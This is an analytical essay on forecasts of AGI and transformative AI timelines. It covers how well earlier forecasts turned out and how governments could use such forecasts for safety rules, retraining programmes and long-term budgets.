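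Andrews and Farboodi mention two more possibilities. AI could make US government bonds safer by improving the government's finances, or it could enrich people who save a lot. They also cite Björkegren's finding that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of models anyone can download. Their own results held up when they removed up to three releases and controlled for other economic news, though 30 dates is a small sample.

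In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Low rates are some evidence that investors as a whole don't expect growth of 30% a year soon. But nobody can convert a yield into a date for transformative AI as long as economists disagree about whether good news about AI raises or lowers yields.

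### Averaging medians into a consensus

80,000 Hours compares the years by which five groups give AGI a 25% chance of arriving. Leaders of AI companies say 2026, Metaculus forecasters 2027, a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety about 2029, published AI researchers about 2032, and the superforecasters of the 2022 tournament 2047. The average is 2032. Without the 2022 superforecasters, who answered before ChatGPT came out, it falls to between 2028 and 2029.

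The details Hadshar gives show that Metaculus, Samotsvety and the tournament used different definitions of AGI, although the comparison describes them as the same. The tournament replaced the Metaculus model car task with an Atari game, which required no robot, and Samotsvety asked only about a difficult Turing test. The superforecasters gave the later date for an easier event, so they were even more sceptical than the comparison suggests.

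Sarma and colleagues have a similar problem when they discuss the gap between HLMI and full automation in the AI Impacts survey. They quote an older definition of HLMI, under which machines need only carry out *most* professions as well as a typical human.

An average of forecasts for different events isn't a forecast of any of them. The main dates in the table are 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, 2030 for Metaculus' general AI, 2042 for HLMI and 2050 for the panel's AGI, and their average is 2037. Adding the 2098 date for full automation, which comes from the same AI Impacts survey as the HLMI date, moves the average 12 years later, to 2049.

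Averaging also works best when the forecasts' errors are independent, and these groups' methods are not entirely independent. Teams in the 2022 tournament cited Metaculus, AI Impacts and Cotra's biological anchors in their explanations, and one team suggested deferring to such sources to some extent. The AI Futures Project takes account of what researchers at AI companies expect. An average of all these groups would therefore count some of the same evidence several times. The overlap also weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears across independent methods.

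Combining forecasts makes sense when people answered the same question at about the same time and under the same conditions, as the panel's experts and superforecasters did. Even then, it is better to average their probabilities than their years. If one person is almost certain an event will happen in 2030 and another is almost certain it will happen in 2070, the average year is 2050, when neither expects it.

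80,000 Hours gives some weight to every group instead of publishing an average date, and concludes that expert opinion can neither rule out nor confirm AGI before 2030. This is a reasonable summary because it reflects the disagreement among the groups. Anyone who needs a single year should choose the event that matters for their decision and use only forecasts of that event.

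## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody has yet settled a forecast of AGI's arrival by criteria that forecasters agreed on in advance. Most of the dates are still to come, and some forecasts are too vague to judge even when the date is close. Anthropic, for example, has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a critic had to define "powerful AI" more precisely before estimating a roughly 6% chance that it arrives by then.

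Only forecasts on shorter-range questions, such as next year's benchmark results or company revenue, can be scored. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly benchmark results would improve, while several famous predictions about jobs and superhuman AI have been too early.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ended a month before ChatGPT came out. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that participants had assigned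 to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

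The four results together are stronger evidence against the superforecasters' forecasts than the olympiad result alone, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023). They weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. But the chance of all four could not have been higher than 2.3%, the chance the superforecasters gave the olympiad result alone. For the experts, the same reasoning gives a chance between 0.2% and 8.6%.

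The participants weren't sceptical about new technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

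The institute scored its own tournament. Its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, led the research that made superforecasters famous, so the institute had little to gain from publishing how badly they forecast AI.

### The 2025 survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most forecasters found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of the 421 forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

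| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

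These forecasters expected fast progress and were mostly close, though their near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the final result, and the median afterward was around 10% above it. The published median combines the two groups, so their errors partly cancelled out.

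Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 30% chance that the rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks would rise from "medium" to "high", and it did. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters had underestimated how much language models could help non-experts.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, although his colleagues were competing. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says he kept his own name off the leaderboard for this reason. Of the staff who agreed to be named, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did worst, relative to other forecasters, on benchmarks where they had expected too much progress.

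### The expert panel's forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the benchmark's hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

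The apparent gain of several years' progress in a few weeks was measured on only 15 problems, as a reader of the post pointed out, so each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had together already solved three.

In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what 80% time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. Most of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year came within three weeks of the survey's opening, though some experts may have answered after METR's update.

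The institute that runs the panel also publishes these comparisons. It wants to use the panel to identify accurate forecasters, so it has a reason to report mistakes as well as successes.

### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 also forecast 32 specific milestones. About six years later, Scott Alexander compared their answers with events in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* and judged them "just right" overall. AI had started writing school essays but still could not fold laundry or beat people at the video game *Angry Birds*. Alexander, who later co-wrote AI 2027, wrote the article soon after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't cover the progress of the past three years.

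In the 2023 survey, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website, or write a song that sounds like a popular musician's new release. Those forecasts aren't due yet.

Their forecasts for mathematics look much too slow. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds up, the median date was about 28 years too late.

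Other groups were more divided. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has stricter criteria. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof.

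### AI 2027 and other detailed predictions

AI 2027 contains many dated details, and its authors have checked those for 2025 themselves. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimate that measurable progress went at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The individual results varied:

- They predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
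- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above their figure of $18 billion.
- The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
- AI's contribution to research speed was well behind, mainly because the authors lowered their estimate of how much it had been helping at the start of 2025.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

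The 65% also depends on averaging over categories. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew roughly as predicted. A category's score can also hide errors in opposite directions. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that an 80% score for revenue and valuation came from combining revenue that was ahead of the scenario with a valuation that was behind it.

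An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable about the SWE-bench prediction, calling it remarkably close because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September. It also listed a score of 80% for Opus 4.1, the model behind the 74.5%, probably from runs that used more computing power. The 74.5% score represents only 2.5 of the 13 points of progress needed to reach the 85% that *AI 2027* predicted.

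The authors have a stake in their scenario, but they published an unflattering overall grade and pointed out their own error. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace doesn't refute their forecasts, since most of their median dates were later than the scenario's. If that pace continued, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

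Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on a 2021 blog post forecasting the years to 2026. One of his AI 2027 co-authors wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he got almost everything right. He expected US restrictions on chip exports to China about two years later than they came, and expected AI to beat people at the board game *Diplomacy* about three years later than it did. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't materialise. The record is impressive, but readers remember this post because it did well, so judging how much foresight it took would also require counting the forgotten forecasts from 2021.

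*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. The "on track" grades are provisional, since a prediction can stay on track until shortly before it fails.

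### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He suggests that when these leaders said something would happen within six months, readers should have expected it in six to 18 months.

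He also graded the forecasts he had made as a member of the expert panel. He had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026. He says AI reached 53% a year early, while the institute's figure is 33%. He did better on the 80% time horizon, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 still looked plausible in October.

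Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also treated percentage points on benchmarks as equal steps, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

He has a stake in the conclusion, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The timing of his comparison also favours that conclusion. He published it in October 2026, more than two months before forecasts for the end of that year could be fully checked. A forecast that AI had already passed was certainly too low, but one that looked too high could still come true. Nearly all the end-of-2026 forecasts already known to be wrong in October would therefore be too low, even if forecasters erred equally in both directions.

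AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website with no named author, gives the opposite impression. It tracks the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 came true, the one about an olympiad gold medal by 2025. It lists four misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
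- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Musk's prediction comes closest to a failed forecast of AGI, though he and his critics never agreed on a test. Altman's could be judged right or wrong, because many companies did use coding agents that year. Five predictions chosen for the attention they drew can't show how accurate company leaders are in general, since careful forecasts attract less attention. But they do show that Todd's rule of six to 18 months would have failed badly for some older predictions, such as Hinton's.

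### Revenue, adoption, productivity and jobs

Forecasters have done worse on revenue than on benchmarks. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion.

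Forecasters could also add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, close to the intended 80%, but for revenue only 58% did.

The same forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

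Later revenue forecasts were mostly too low as well. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI 2027 forecast that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. On adoption, most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%.

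The pattern was different in an older Metaculus tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by then. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance. These indicators don't test forecasts about productivity or jobs. Prieto worked for Open Philanthropy and warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked his analysis.

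Very few forecasts of AI's economic effects can be checked against outcomes yet. Todd reports that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that there hasn't been one. That forecast was correct but easy, because large changes in either are unusual. Hinton's prediction about radiologists is the clearest settled forecast about an occupation, and it was wrong. It is too early to judge the growth forecasts by Karger and colleagues, which start with the period 2025–29, or the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections, which run to 2035. Nobody can yet tell from a track record whether economists or AI researchers forecast these effects better.

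### From benchmark scores to arrival dates

The forecasters in the 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for HLMI was 2030. The AI Futures Project writes in its post on the survey that this would "naively" indicate that HLMI is on track for 2030. That inference is weak, because forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. Their average scores were −0.014 and +0.059, respectively. The difference is tiny compared with the range of scores on the leaderboard, about −6 to 2, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

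Epoch AI's explanation is that some people have late dates because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, and others because they think high scores are a poor measure of how close HLMI is. A forecaster of the second kind can predict every score correctly and still expect HLMI decades from now. The comparison also included few people with very late dates (nine in ten of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2040), so it can't test the views of someone who expects AGI in 2070.

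How much a benchmark result should change a forecast depends on how much its probability differs between early and late arrival. Suppose a reader thinks early and late arrival are equally likely, then sees a high score that had a 60% chance if arrival is early and a 40% chance if it is late. Her probability of early arrival should rise from 50% to 60%. If the score had been equally likely either way, her forecast should not change.

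Five such results would raise the odds to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6:1 (a probability of 88%), but only if they were independent. One advance can raise many scores. When o3 was announced, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to about 72%, and the best score on FrontierMath rose too. If a single new training method produced all five results, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and the probability should stay near 60%. For the same reason, a forecaster who guessed correctly about that method would do well on all five questions and look more skilled than she is.

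The choice of questions matters just as much. The 2022 tournament had many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so a formula that assumed no change did well. The same formula would have failed badly on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey. Prieto found no overall bias in the Metaculus tournament, because forecasts that were too low on benchmarks offset forecasts that were too high on other questions. A different mix of questions would have made the same forecasters look too optimistic or too pessimistic. Survey writers also tend to choose benchmarks with room for improvement, and these benchmarks favour easily checked tasks, a bias that Naam criticised.

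The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the short-term accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament and their views on long-term risks. This is limited evidence about AI timelines, because the accuracy scores covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, and the long-term questions were about catastrophes. The next set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

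Short-term results are more informative when a long-term forecast depends on them. If a superforecaster expected AGI late in the century because she thought AI was many years from an olympiad gold medal, the medal undermines part of her argument and she should move her date earlier. A superforecaster who always expected the medal by 2025, but thinks AGI also needs reliable robots or years of unsupervised work, has learned much less from it.

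## Using the forecasts for planning

An unproven forecast can still help someone who has to decide now, as long as it concerns the event the decision depends on. A government, for example, needs one forecast to set safety rules for the most capable AI systems, another to decide how much worker retraining to fund, and a third to choose a growth rate for a thirty-year budget.

### Which forecast for which decision

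Safety rules depend on forecasts of when a system will arrive, and above all on the chance that it arrives well before the median year. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. The most relevant forecasts are therefore those of when systems will exist inside AI companies, such as the AI Futures Project's. The expert panel's median of 2050 would mislead a regulator because it is for AGI that is on sale and that most panelists recognise as AGI. Even so, the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of such AGI by 2039.

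AI could also develop dangerous abilities before it meets any definition of AGI. At a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), policymakers and security experts broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could pose serious risks, even though timelines are uncertain. They linked the risks to growing abilities rather than to a single milestone.

A retraining programme depends on forecasts of AI's effects on particular occupations. The middle of the distribution is the best guide to the programme's normal size, since unused places cost money every year and an agency can add more if layoffs rise. Exposure scores are the most likely to mislead. In a typical US city with 100,000 jobs, about 11,000 are in office support, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection implies that about 440 of those will disappear in ten years. An official who mistook the 19% of workers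 with high exposure for job losses would plan for 19,000 of them.

The bureau assumes full employment, so its projection is only a starting point. The speed of change also matters. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) points out that employers lay off fewer people if demand for a skill falls gradually, because some workers retire and newcomers choose other fields. Federal Reserve economists have found only small and mixed effects on the labour market so far (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). But Sarma and colleagues warn that expanding retraining or unemployment insurance takes years of legislative and administrative work, so an agency that plans for the middle of the forecast range should prepare in advance to expand these programmes quickly.

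A thirty-year budget depends on productivity growth over the whole period, so it should also start from the middle of the distribution. The year AGI arrives is a poor predictor of tax revenue. A headline about savings from AI can also mislead. In *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, Bove (2026) warns that longer lives, a shrinking labour force and an AI arms race could reduce the savings. According to CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, the US government will run deficits totalling $24.4 trillion from 2027 to 2036. Even if all $2.2 trillion came in that decade, 91% of the borrowing would remain.

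### When it pays to start early

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a government is considering a national laboratory for testing AI systems, which would take five years to build. The laboratory would open at the end of 2031 if the government starts now, or at the end of 2036 if it waits for its next review in five years. Starting now would cost an extra $1 billion, because the laboratory would run for five more years. If a certain dangerous kind of AI system arrives before the laboratory opens, it would do $10 billion more damage than if the laboratory were already open.

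Starting now prevents that damage only if the system arrives between 2032 and 2036. Before then the laboratory is late either way, and afterwards it is ready either way. If *q* is the chance of arrival in those five years, starting now pays when

*q* × $10 billion > $1 billion,

or when *q* is above 10%. This threshold is the cost of being early divided by the cost of being late. The table applies it to three invented forecasts:

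| Forecast | Median | Chance by end of 2031 | Chance by end of 2036 | Chance in 2032–36 | Expected saving | Start now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 2045 | 10% | 30% | 20% | $2.0 billion | Yes |
| Narrow | 2045 | 1% | 5% | 4% | $0.4 billion | No |
| Very early | 2029 | 80% | 88% | 8% | $0.8 billion | No |

The wide and narrow forecasts both have a median of 2045 but lead to opposite decisions, so a government that knew only the median could not tell which decision was right.

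Under the very early forecast, starting now does not pay, because a laboratory that opens in 2031 is little protection against a system that arrives in 2029. Someone with that forecast would do better with something quicker, such as requiring companies to share their own test results. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend giving priority to actions that governments can carry out quickly, because many preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest timelines. The calculation leaves out any value the laboratory would have if it opened after the system arrived. If opening in 2031 instead of 2036 still prevented $2 billion of damage after an early arrival, the expected saving would rise to $2.4 billion (0.08 × 10 + 0.8 × 2), and starting now would pay. The other two answers would stay the same.

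A real forecast can fall close to the threshold. The 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2047. Drawing a straight line between those two points gives about a 9% chance that HLMI arrives in 2032–36, so small changes in the assumed costs could change the decision.

Those costs are often harder to estimate than the probabilities. A common argument for preparing early is that being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too soon. But if the assumed damage is $1 trillion, the threshold drops to 0.1%, and almost any forecast justifies the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that people can use this argument to defend almost any precaution. They also list easily overlooked costs of acting early, such as rules that favour large companies over start-ups and prevent some research. If such costs added another $1 billion, the threshold with the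 original damage estimate would be 20%, and even the wide forecast would only break even.

### RAND's advice

In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of looking for the most accurate date. They say governments should prepare for AI scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to cope with, including some with short timelines. In the same way, military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

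The review sorts policies by how much they depend on timelines. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if transformative AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs only if it is further off. The review recommends that governments state their assumptions about timelines openly and revisit them as evidence comes in.

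The laboratory in the example would be useful on any timeline. If it did $1 billion worth of useful work on ordinary AI systems by the end of 2036, starting early would have no net cost, and the government would hardly need a forecast. But almost any agency can claim that its project is useful in every scenario, so somebody still has to estimate how useful the project would be.

The researchers found wrong and even invented citations in the drafts that three language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) wrote for the review. They say that each co-author then checked every reference. The accuracy of the citations matters more for the review's factual claims than for its advice, which readers can judge on its merits.

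### RAND's triggers in late 2026

The review gives two examples of events that should make planners reconsider long timelines:

- AI systems show that they can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own.
- AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

METR's published time horizons do not show that AI has reached the first trigger. The Mythos preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours in May 2026, and reaching two working weeks, or 80 hours, would take another 4.7 doublings. If each doubling took four months, AI would reach that length in late 2027. But the trigger does not specify a success rate, and some people might consider it met much sooner, after a single impressive project.

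The second had probably not happened either, at least at Anthropic, where METR found that people mostly used AI as an assistant. This is harder to check because the review does not specify how to measure the share. If AI writes all of a company's code but people choose every experiment, the company could report a high or low percentage, depending on whether it measures by tasks, hours or importance.

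The review also tracks broader indicators, some of which have changed quickly. Early in 2026, it described AI as well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September the best score was 94%. The economic indicators have changed much less. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effect on overall productivity was still small, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

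Sarma and colleagues advise against treating such indicators as trip wires that set off a policy automatically. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone has caused a dramatic change in policy. That history also suggests that governments will ignore a trigger that doesn't commit them to any action. As a compromise, governments could commit in advance to holding a formal review within, say, 60 days of a trigger, and leave the choice of policy to that review.

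### AI in the US budget outlook

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, already includes AI in its forecasts. In its February outlook (CBO, 2026), wider use of generative AI raises productivity growth, while an ageing population holds back the labour supply. The forecast reflects economic developments up to 3 December 2025.

Dynan and colleagues report that the CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector over the next decade. The CBO also expects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would be without AI (Bove, 2026, *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*). These figures are consistent because the sector makes up about three-quarters of the economy, so ten years of faster productivity growth add about 0.75% directly, and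 extra investment can account for the rest.

The CBO's figure is close to Acemoglu's 0.07 points and well below the OECD's 0.25–0.6. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that growth will average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036 and that unemployment will settle at 4.2% in 2032. Labour force participation is projected to fall from 62.5% to 61.9% by 2036, which the CBO attributes to changes in the make-up of the population. The think tank AEI notes that the Trump administration expects growth of 3.0% a year.

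A small AI effect is a defensible central assumption for the next ten years. It is less useful for a thirty-year budget, because the CBO has not published a figure for AI's effect after the first decade. The CBO does list growth from AI among its main uncertainties.

Dynan and colleagues explore that uncertainty with four scenarios but do not assign them probabilities. In the mildest, AI adds 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. In the most extreme, it adds one percentage point, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population.

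The CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. In the mildest scenario, debt would reach only 136%, which is 39 points lower. But 30 of those points come from spending growing more slowly than GDP. Under current law, for example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired follow prices, so they would fall behind workers' rising incomes. Congress has historically kept much of its other spending roughly stable relative to GDP. If it let all spending grow with GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain.

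CBO director Phillip Swagel estimates that, with interest rates of 4–5%, US real GDP would have to grow by 5–6% a year to stabilise the debt, according to UA.News' *CBO chief estimates US needs 5–6% real GDP growth to stabilize debt*. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave only a 10% chance to growth above 5.0% in the late 2040s. A government that relied on AI to stabilise its debt would therefore need an outcome that most of these economists consider unlikely.

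### When the reader can change the outcome

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone planning a retraining programme can adjust for this by estimating how likely a slowdown is. But for a minister or company leader who could order one, that likelihood depends partly on her own decision, so she needs separate forecasts of what happens if she orders a slowdown and if she doesn't. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because a probability alone doesn't show whether a particular policy would change it.

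AI companies faced this choice in 2026. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer. In September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A forecast that assumes no slowdown can't show how much time such pauses gain, which depends partly on competitors. Suppose one company would build a superhuman AI researcher in June 2027 and its closest rival would build one that September. If only the first company pauses for six months, the rival gets there first and the milestone is delayed by three months. If both pause for six months, the delay is six months.

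Pauses also make the forecast harder to judge. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, the forecasters could say the pauses meant their condition was not met, while critics could say the pauses were too short to matter. The forecasters could prevent this dispute by stating how many months of delay count as substantial.

Forecasts can also affect the outcome by influencing other people. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of computer chips. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for planning, and Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. Forecasts of early AGI could similarly attract money and talent, which would bring AGI closer. They could also frighten governments into slowing it down, in which case a sound forecast might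 look like a false alarm.

### The reaction to later dates in November 2025

AI 2027's influence made its authors' later revisions a political issue. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo said his timelines had lengthened, with AGI now more likely around 2030. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated this as proof that US policy rested on a fantasy. By his account, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry and felt misled.

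Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out. He thought it helped companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money by making AGI seem imminent. In his view, AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term, so government policy and huge investments now needed rethinking.

Sarma and colleagues drew almost the opposite conclusion. They saw the revision as a healthy response to evidence and thought the difference between 2027 and 2030 mattered little in practice. Both dates were far earlier than the forecasts of 2050 or later that had been common five years before.

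Marcus has a point that anyone who justified a policy by saying AGI would come in 2027 needed a new argument once the date moved. But a median of 2030 could easily leave a one-in-three chance of AGI before Trump's term ends in January 2029. The scenario team had also never agreed on 2027 as a median.

Sarma and colleagues' reply works better for some decisions than for others. A laboratory that takes five years to build, if begun in November 2025, would open in late 2030, too late for AGI in 2027 and probably for AGI in 2030 too. A two-year project begun at the same time would be ready in late 2027, well before AGI in 2030 but too late if AGI arrived earlier in 2027. The three-year difference can therefore determine whether quick preparations are finished in time.

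The AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts later, but it moved them earlier again in April 2026. A government that had cancelled its preparations because of the 2030 median would have had reason to restart them within five months.
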